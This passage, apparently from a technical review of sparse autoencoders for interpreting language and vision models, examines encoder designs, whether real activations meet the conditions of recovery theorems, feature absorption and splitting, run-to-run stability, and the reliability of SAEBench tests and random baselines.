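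The MP-SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0, and also more than Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. But they did worse than both on two tests of the latents themselves. Sparse probing, run on more than 140 datasets, measures how well one or 16 latents can predict a labelled property of the text. The second test measures absorption, the problem that MP-SAEs had seemed to solve in the synthetic test.

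The two outcomes may have the same cause. In absorption, the atom for a specific feature also contains the direction of a more general one, so a single latent can represent both features. The SAE can then use the spare latent to reduce the error elsewhere, and a stronger encoder can do this more effectively. Chanin describes the analysis as not rigorous and recommends MP-SAEs to researchers who develop SAE methods, but not as a first choice for interpreting language models.

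*SynthSAEBench* provides more direct evidence because it uses synthetic data whose true features are known. The data includes correlated features, hierarchies and superposition. On this benchmark, MP-SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. The third step in the example with $x = (2.2, 1.6)$ shows how an extra atom can remove an error without being part of the true code. Given these results and Chanin's, better reconstruction is weak evidence that an iterative encoder has found better features. This also weakens the case for MP-SAEs on vision models, where their main advantage was better reconstruction.

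### A fast encoder with a few corrections

A hybrid encoder predicts a code in one pass and then improves it with a few solver steps. The error bounds for ISTA and FISTA are both proportional to the squared distance between the starting code and the best one, so a prediction that halves this distance cuts the required steps to a quarter for ISTA and to about half for FISTA.

Fujita tested a hybrid method on images, using several layers of sparse codes in which each layer's dictionary reconstructs the code below. A LISTA-style encoder produced the initial codes, and a few ISTA-style steps refined them. The hybrid did better than the encoder alone and was much faster than long runs of ISTA or FISTA. Each method learned its own dictionary, so part of the improvement may come from better atoms. The dictionaries were also small and did not necessarily have more atoms than dimensions, so the experiment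 provides little evidence about dictionaries with millions of atoms.

For those, a solver could avoid most of its computation by considering only the latents that the encoder scores highest. With 1,000 candidates and *d* = 4,096, an ISTA step takes about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP, so 100 steps take roughly 1% of the computation of one encoder pass over 16.8 million atoms. There are also only a million inner products between the candidates. However, the solver can't recover an atom that the encoder leaves out. If the atoms are random and 128 are active with coefficients of 1, the top 1,000 scores from a tied encoder should include about 123 of them. In practice, some atoms are similar and some coefficients are weak, so the encoder would probably miss more.

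*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude searched for better SAE designs and arrived at an encoder that resembles one and a half to two steps of LISTA. The post reports mixed results on language models so far, with nothing decisive on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. Too many steps seemed to let the SAE overfit by exploiting correlations between features or noise from superposition.

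## Do real activations meet the conditions of the guarantees?

Real activations meet the conditions only in part, and a better solver can't fix that. The theorems assume that codes are sparse and atoms overlap little. Those about learning a dictionary also assume that atoms appear in varied combinations. In language and vision models, a sparse code captures most of a typical activation, but some features are active on a large share of tokens, many occur together, and a few lie on curves. Researchers also have to guess how many features there are and how many are active at once.

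### Are activations sparse?

An early direct test came from Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They learned dictionaries by classical sparse coding and scored the codes with a normalised loss,

$$\frac{\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1}{\lambda\, \|z\|_\infty},$$

where $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest coefficient, and the numerator and denominator are averages over many activations. If the reconstruction is perfect and the *k* active coefficients are equal, the score is *k*.

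On synthetic data, the score matched the true number of active atoms up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also clearly separated three sparse datasets from three others. Token embeddings, the vectors that enter a language model's first layer, scored much lower than random Gaussian data in every BERT, TinyStories and GPT model tested. In four small BERT models, all layers looked sparse, especially the first and last.

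These results support sparsity, but the score can't confirm codes with 60 or 128 active atoms. It also understates the number of active atoms when a few coefficients are large. For example, a code with one coefficient of 10 and fifty of 1 has 51 active atoms but a score of 6. Deng and colleagues add that the test may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, as they would under superposition, because sparse sums then look almost Gaussian.

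Later work found that some features aren't sparse. SAEs for language models often contain *dense* latents, active on 10 to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates them. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense latents appeared again. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction.

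A few dense features only change the constants in the guarantees. Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms, so 50 of them might span about 25 of the model's 2,304 dimensions. Researchers could remove those dimensions and apply the theorems to the rest.

The part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct is a bigger problem. Suppose that a code has 60 coefficients of 1 and that noise makes up 20% of the activation's variance. This is about the level that remained in the fits for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B, however wide the dictionary. The code then has length 7.7 and the noise 3.9. The constant $C_1$ in Candès's theorem is at least 4, so the theorem's error bound is at least about 15.5, twice the error from setting every coefficient to zero. Random noise would do much less harm than this worst case, because in 768 dimensions it would change each atom's inner product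 with the activation by only about 0.14.

The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct doesn't look random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear functions of the original activations to predict this error on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. These predictions explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15 to 72% of the variance in the error itself. The first result is stronger evidence against randomness, because random noise of constant strength would have almost the same length on every token, leaving little to predict. The error itself would be partly predictable even if it were pure noise, because it is part of the activation.

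For a fixed L0, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew. Shi and colleagues recount one possible explanation, that an activation contains a dense component as well as a sparse sum. Candès's theorem would still hold for such activations, but its error bound would be too loose to be useful.

### Are the atoms nearly orthogonal?

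Nobody can measure the angles between a model's true features, so the evidence comes from learned atoms. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, compared each atom with its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The atoms were closer to their neighbours than random vectors would be, but few were near-copies. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined more closely, all of these neighbours were dead. Near-copies were a meaningful share of the atoms in SAEs they trained on Inception-v1, a vision network, possibly because an L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates.

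A single pair of atoms with a similarity of 0.97 or −0.97 limits the coherence guarantee to activations that use only one atom. Such pairs may do little harm to recovery in practice, because researchers can delete dead copies and treat two opposite atoms as one atom whose coefficient may have either sign.

The arrangement of the other atoms may matter more. The earlier estimate that L1 minimisation can recover 60 atoms in 768 dimensions is for atoms in random directions. But Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features form clusters or circles, because their overlap helps the network reconstruct them. If large models do the same, the atoms that most often occur together are the hardest to separate, and a solver will recover fewer than 60.

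### Do features occur independently and equally often?

Correlations between features matter when researchers have to learn the dictionary. If the dictionary is already known, the guarantees cover every sufficiently sparse code, whether or not its features are correlated. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that learns from differences between the activations of paired texts, such as two descriptions of a frame that differ in colour and texture but not in shape. Its theorem allows correlated concepts, even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair. The theorem doesn't apply if two concepts always change together, because no pair then shows either one changing alone. It also requires at least as many dimensions as changing concepts, so it doesn't cover superposition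 among them.

Three well-known failures of SAEs show what correlations can do. The examples below use perpendicular directions of length 1 for "dog", "corgi" and "greyhound".

In *feature splitting*, several specific latents replace a general one. Suppose every passage about dogs names one of two breeds, so each activation is "dog" plus "corgi" or "dog" plus "greyhound". The true dictionary has three atoms and uses two at a time. A dictionary with one atom for each sum needs only two atoms, uses one at a time, and reconstructs the same activations perfectly. It has a lower L1 penalty but no latent for dogs in general.

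*Absorption* occurs when the general feature also appears alone. The SAE then keeps a "dog" latent for passages that name no breed and uses a combined "dog plus corgi" atom for corgis. This lowers the L1 norm of a corgi's code from 2 to 1.41, but leaves the "dog" latent inactive on corgis.

*Hedging* is the mixing of correlated features in one latent when an SAE has too few latents to represent them separately. Suppose that half the passages about dogs also mention a leash, and that the SAE has one latent for both features. If the latent's atom points along "dog", the average squared error is 0.5. If the atom tilts towards "leash", to $(0.85, 0.53)$, the average squared error with the best codes falls to 0.19. Training therefore produces a latent that mixes the two features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that similar mixing occurs when an SAE has enough latents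 but is limited to using too few of them at once.

The guarantee fails when one feature occurs only when another does, because the true dictionary no longer gives the sparsest codes. More data or a better solver would not help. Weaker correlations do less damage because the informative combinations of features still occur, but an SAE must be trained on more activations to get enough of them.

Unequal frequencies mostly affect how much data is needed. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found that a latent's frequency is roughly proportional to its rank raised to the power −0.57 or −0.74. The 10,000th most frequent latent is therefore active about 14 or 30 times less often than the 100th, and needs proportionally more tokens to provide the same number of examples. If an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, the rarest features may get no latent. Michaud and colleagues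 cite evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet that SAEs learn concepts approximately in order of frequency.

### Fragmented concepts in vision models

Standard SAEs for vision models also treat the patches of an image as independent. Their training loss sums the errors and penalties of individual patches, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that treating patches as independent is why a latent for grass, for example, can be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn. They show that a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than random patches from the same image do.

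Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, gives patch $i$ a code with two parts. The smooth part $s_i$ comes from the neighbouring patches alone. The local part $r_i$ comes from what the smooth part fails to reconstruct. Besides the usual error and sparsity terms, training minimises

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big[\sum_{i \sim j} w_{ij}\big(\|s_i - s_j\|_2^2 - \|r_i - r_j\|_2^2\big) + \kappa \sum_i \|r_i\|_2^2\Big],$$

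where the first sum covers neighbouring patches, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the whole term. It pushes smooth codes to agree with their neighbours and local codes to differ from them. The term with $\kappa$ keeps the local codes from growing without limit.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on synthetic 16 × 16 grids with known atoms and codes. They varied how smooth and how local the concepts were, and ran 300 matched comparisons for each activation function. The table gives the share of comparisons that Spatial-SAE won. F1 here measures how accurately the SAE identifies which atoms are active.

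| Activation function | MCC | F1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Adding the spatial term to an otherwise identical SAE raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the two-part code doesn't explain the whole improvement.

They then trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for photographs with labelled regions. With TopK, the F1 of the best latent for each labelled class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the labels. A measure of how consistent the codes are within a region rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail. The standard SAE had a higher $R^2$, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly.

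Part of the gain follows from the design, since the new loss encourages neighbours to agree and the region measure is higher when they do. The synthetic data also had spatial structure, although Mencattini and colleagues did not draw it from the statistical model behind Spatial-SAE. The higher F1 on labelled classes is more persuasive evidence.

Dependence between patches doesn't violate the conditions of the recovery theorems, which apply to each activation separately. But standard SAEs don't use this dependence, which could help distinguish between dictionaries that fit individual patches equally well. Splitting and absorption are caused by dependence between features within one activation, which the study did not test.

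### Does each feature have one direction?

Some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, and Shi and colleagues describe a language model that represents character counts along a curve. A circle lies in a plane, so two signed atoms, or four with nonnegative coefficients, are enough to reconstruct it. The code becomes somewhat less sparse, which only changes the constants. But if the activations fill the plane evenly, any two perpendicular directions in it fit equally well. The guarantee for individual atoms then no longer holds, and the data determine at best the plane.

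Curved features could also waste latents. An SAE can cover a circle with many atoms, each active on a short arc, and every extra atom slightly reduces the loss. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would stop an SAE from learning rarer features. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation gives feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to

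$$i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features that the SAE represents grows in proportion to its width $m$. If $\beta < \alpha$, most of the latents represent common features, and the number of features represented grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would represent only five times as many features. One curved feature may be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents represented just 3 million features.

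Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shape of the features. Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. When the distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic because features vary in strength. Gemma Scope's SAEs also have few near-copies, which suggests that they don't cover curves with large numbers of atoms.

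The value of $\alpha$ is just as uncertain. Michaud and colleagues infer 0.5 to 0.7 from the latent frequencies in Gemma Scope. But their formula gives a negative $\alpha$ when frequencies fall as a power law with exponent 0.57 or 0.74, and a negative $\alpha$ would rule out the bad case. Neither estimate is reliable if latents don't correspond to features one to one.

A direction can also lack a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite latents in Gemma 2 2B that seem to track whichever topics a text is currently discussing. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for its buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When they steered the model along the directions of the most responsive pairs, a language model judged whether the output matched examples of either latent. The judge answered "unclear" in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples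 came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. A recovery theorem could cover such a direction even though no single description of it would fit every text.

### Are k and m known?

Researchers choose an SAE's L0 without knowing how many features are active, and often treat the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a wrong choice also changes the atoms the SAE learns. Their simplest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training added a component of the first feature to each of the other four atoms. When the correlation was negative, the added component was negative too. They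 suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88. Researchers who compared the two by reconstruction error would choose the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution isn't a local minimum of the expected error.

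Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, but many others remained correct. It was also easier to correct, since SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 did not fully recover. When L0 is a large fraction of the activation dimension, the SAE may no longer be usefully sparse. On GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found solutions with many dense latents from about *k* = 256, and especially at *k* = 512.

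Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a suitable L0 for a real model from the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, which was lowest at the true L0 in the larger synthetic test. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and latents were best at predicting labelled properties of text near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may mix correlated features. The estimate is less precise than in the synthetic tests because the similarity for Gemma was almost flat over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to improve while others got worse, so there may be no single L0 that suits them all.

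JumpReLU may reduce the problem because each latent has its own threshold. In the synthetic test, a wide range of penalty strengths gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. On Gemma, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high.

The guarantee therefore fails if L0 is too low and weakens if L0 is too high. It also depends on the number of features, which is unknown. With 32,768 atoms and 200 active, the rule of thumb for L1 minimisation requires about 2,040 dimensions. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so both narrowly meet the requirement. If these models represent a million features, the requirement rises to about 3,400 dimensions, which is more than either model has.

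## How well do sparse autoencoders recover features in practice?

Because the true features of a real model are unknown, researchers judge SAEs by how well they recover known features from synthetic data, how similar the results are across random seeds, and how useful the latents are for some task. SAEs have done worse on all three measures than their reconstruction error would suggest, although some of the tests are themselves unreliable.

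### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as true features. They made each synthetic activation by summing a random subset of these features, 20 on average, with random positive coefficients. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct width and L0, and compared each true feature with its closest atom.

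When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them frequent ones.

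Explained variance can be this high because common features contribute most of it. In the data with unequal frequencies, each feature's chance of being active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, so the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all occurrences. TopK's result is better than it first appears, because the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

On the data with equal frequencies, the three SAEs explained 67% of the variance with almost no correct atoms. The reason here is different. A wide dictionary can approximate nearly any vector. Among 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so one step of matching pursuit removes about 12% of the squared error. By this rough estimate, 20 steps explain around 90% of the variance even if the activations are pure noise. Low reconstruction error is therefore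 weak evidence that an SAE has found the right atoms.

In one respect, the data Korznikov and colleagues used was harder than real activations, though they argue that more realistic data would only be harder. The rule of thumb for L1 minimisation requires about 200 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200. They used half that many, so even a solver with the true dictionary would probably have failed to find the codes. The SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, 160 of them active. The rule requires about 1,960 dimensions for that, fewer than Gemma's 2,304.

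*SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The rule requires only about 420 dimensions for this many features at this sparsity. To make an activation, the software draws correlated random numbers and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold, set so that a few features are common and most are rare. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and no two siblings can be active together. The software removes any combination that breaks these tree constraints, then gives the remaining features random strengths and adds them up.

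The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because real models probably have more features than any SAE has latents. Even so, an SAE could get a perfect score by learning the 4,096 most common features exactly. None came close. In a later audit of SAE tests, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five kinds on this data. Their average cosine similarity to the matched true features was between 0.56 and 0.79. (Both papers call this measure MCC, but it is the decoder cosine similarity defined earlier.)

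The SAEs also had difficulty identifying when a feature was active. The best ones reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw synthetic activations reached 0.974. The regression was trained on labels, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that a linear classifier can detect the features almost perfectly. Raising L0 made the SAEs miss fewer occurrences of a feature but produce more false positives.

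Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which exploit the noise from superposition, explained more variance but recovered the features less well as the number of dimensions fell.

The ranking of SAE types also seems to depend on training settings. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four SAEs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last instead of first. They used a slightly different measure of recovery, which lets several features share one atom, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order.

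*SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, since they fail even when every feature is a linear direction. That follows for the synthetic data, but real models could also have features that aren't linear, and an SAE that passed every synthetic test could still fail on those.

### How many latents do two seeds share?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

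"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seed. In one comparison, only 42% of the latents were shared, and for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. The share fell as dictionaries got wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which partly explains why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement.

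Differences between runs could be harmless. If a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, each run might learn a different sample of real features. We can check this using the nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained. If every latent independently had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight runs, only about 1% would appear in just one run, but about 35% did. There seems to be a core of latents that most runs find and a large remainder that rarely or never recurs.

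Some of that remainder looks meaningful. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Its cosine similarity to its closest counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret.

More training data helps, but an SAE's reconstructions stop improving long before its latents stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million activations gave reconstructions nearly as good as training on the full set, but only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the full-data SAE. With 50 million activations,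 29% of the latents matched.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs converge on the same latents if they share a training objective, have enough data, and reach an optimal solution, provided that all optimal solutions contain the same features. More data can't make the last condition hold. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. A feature that fills a plane would produce this pattern, because different runs would recover the same plane but different axes within it.

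### Making dictionaries more stable

One remedy is to restrict where the atoms can point. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which deals with large vision models, makes every atom a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the atoms within the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest convex region that contains it, so they can't drift to directions where there are no activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this made dictionaries more similar between runs.

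The restriction can also exclude the correct feature directions. In the earlier example, every activation about dogs was "dog" plus "corgi" or "dog" plus "greyhound". Any average of these contains some breed as well as "dog", so no atom can point along "dog" alone. The closest possible atom has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with "dog". Every run might find that atom, in which case the dictionary would be stable across runs but would still lack the true "dog" direction.

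Nelson and colleagues take a different approach, based on the restricted isometry property (RIP). The RIP covers every possible set of atoms, which makes it impractical to check. Their *approximate RIP* covers only sets that occur in practice. Take the codes of two activations, and let $S$ be the atoms active in either one. The dictionary must nearly preserve the length of every vector built from the atoms in $S$. They measure how far it falls short by

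$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} (a_i^\top a_j)^2 ,$$

which is an atom's total squared overlap with the other atoms in the set, averaged over the set. Training adds a penalty on this quantity, calculated for the $2k$ latents with the largest scores.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, if both satisfy the condition, reconstruct accurately and use their atoms in varied enough combinations. The differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The last requirement rules out a "corgi" atom that is active only when "dog" is, because any two codes that share "corgi" also share "dog". Real SAEs also leave too much error for the theorem to guarantee much about them. Those that Nelson and colleagues trained failed to reconstruct 15 to 24% of the squared length of real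 activations.

The experiment tested three changes to a TopK SAE, added one at a time. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients, a penalty discourages overlap, and a five-step encoder similar to LISTA replaces the single-pass encoder. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. In the table, "code overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Activations | SAE | Reconstruction error | DCS between runs | Code overlap |
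|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK, penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK, penalty, five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK, penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK, penalty, five steps | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

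On both models, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error was the least stable. Allowing negative coefficients improved the dictionary the most. On Pythia, the penalty reduced $\mathcal{R}$ as intended, from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for random atoms. But the codes became less stable on Pythia and more stable only on DINOv2.

On synthetic data, the version with all three changes was almost perfectly stable, with a DCS of 0.999 and a code overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.606 and 0.113 for TopK. The test favoured the new design because the synthetic codes included negative coefficients, which a TopK SAE can represent only with two atoms per feature.

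If runs with different seeds learn different dictionaries, at least one of the dictionaries is incomplete or wrong. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the dictionaries are correct, because absorption and hedging lower the training loss whatever the seed, so the runs can share the same errors.

### Are the latents useful?

If a latent represents a concept cleanly, researchers should be able to use it to detect that concept. Sparse probing tests this by training a classifier on only the few latents whose activations differ most between texts with and without a labelled property.

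In 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on the raw activations. They tested conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, including few training examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. As Chanin recounts, the SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. The result with few examples is the most informative, because the classifier would have had very little left to learn if an SAE had isolated the concept in one or two latents. Chanin also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that steering a model with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it.

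These results are better evidence about whether SAEs are worth using than about whether their latents are features. A model may not represent a human-labeled concept as a single feature. Logistic regression can combine many features to fit the label, while a sparse probe can use only a few.

### SAEBench and its reliability

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues collected several such tests in SAEBench (2025). In addition to sparse probing and automated interpretability, it includes three tests in which researchers change or switch off latents:

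- RAVEL: researchers change some latents for a word such as "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan, and check that it still gives French as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): they train a classifier on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men, and try to remove the bias by switching off latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): they switch off the latents for one class, such as a profession, and check that classifiers for other classes still work.

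Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any variation came from the test. The last column of the table shows the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
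| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents switched off, scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data, SCR ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one built from the true features. TPP scores at the usual setting of 10 latents did not correlate with how well the atoms matched the true features. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics.

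Sparse probing scores correlated with the ground truth, at 0.55 to 0.82 on a mixed set of synthetic tasks, but they can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy on almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' atoms and the true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers mostly use these tests to choose between similar designs, which is what the tests do worst. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. Nelson and colleagues' four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on SAEBench's sparse probing test, a smaller gap than Chanin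 could reliably detect with any version of that test.

### Comparison with random baselines

A high score is little evidence that an SAE has recovered features if an SAE with random parts scores just as high. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, freezing either the atoms or the encoder at random values. In a third version, which they call soft-frozen, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12.

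| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen atoms | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as well as the trained one in automated interpretability (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current tests therefore can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

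It is too strong to say that the baselines match the trained SAEs. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.5, the baselines with five latents achieved only 64 to 85% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. All the RAVEL scores at layer 19 of Gemma were between 0.49 and 0.52, so that test could hardly have distinguished between any two SAEs there.

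The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, about 30 times that of a typical random vector in 2,304 dimensions. When the atoms are frozen, the encoder still learns, and it can detect real features even if the atoms are meaningless. Probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' values, so good scores on those tests don't show that the dictionary is right. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion even if SAEs do learn real features.

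The result for the frozen encoder is more troubling. Each latent responds to a random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and its atom, yet about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Among 73,728 random directions, some will line up with a recognisable topic by chance.

In vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs at four layers of CLIP by looking at the images that activated each latent. At two layers, some trained latents were clearly more coherent than the untrained ones. At the other two, many trained latents were as hard to interpret as the untrained ones.

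They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each test. Their own probing used the five-dataset version, which Chanin found much noisier than the 113-dataset version. Repeating the comparison on the larger set would therefore give a better estimate of how much training adds.

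## How much error comes from the encoder and how much from the dictionary?

An SAE can produce a wrong code because its encoder assigns the wrong coefficients to good atoms, or because the atoms are wrong. The difference matters because researchers can replace the encoder of a trained SAE with a solver, but fixing a bad dictionary requires retraining, perhaps with a different method. Theorems show that a one-pass encoder always leaves some error. In experiments with known features, this error is the main problem only when the dictionary is already almost right.

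### Why one pass can't be exact

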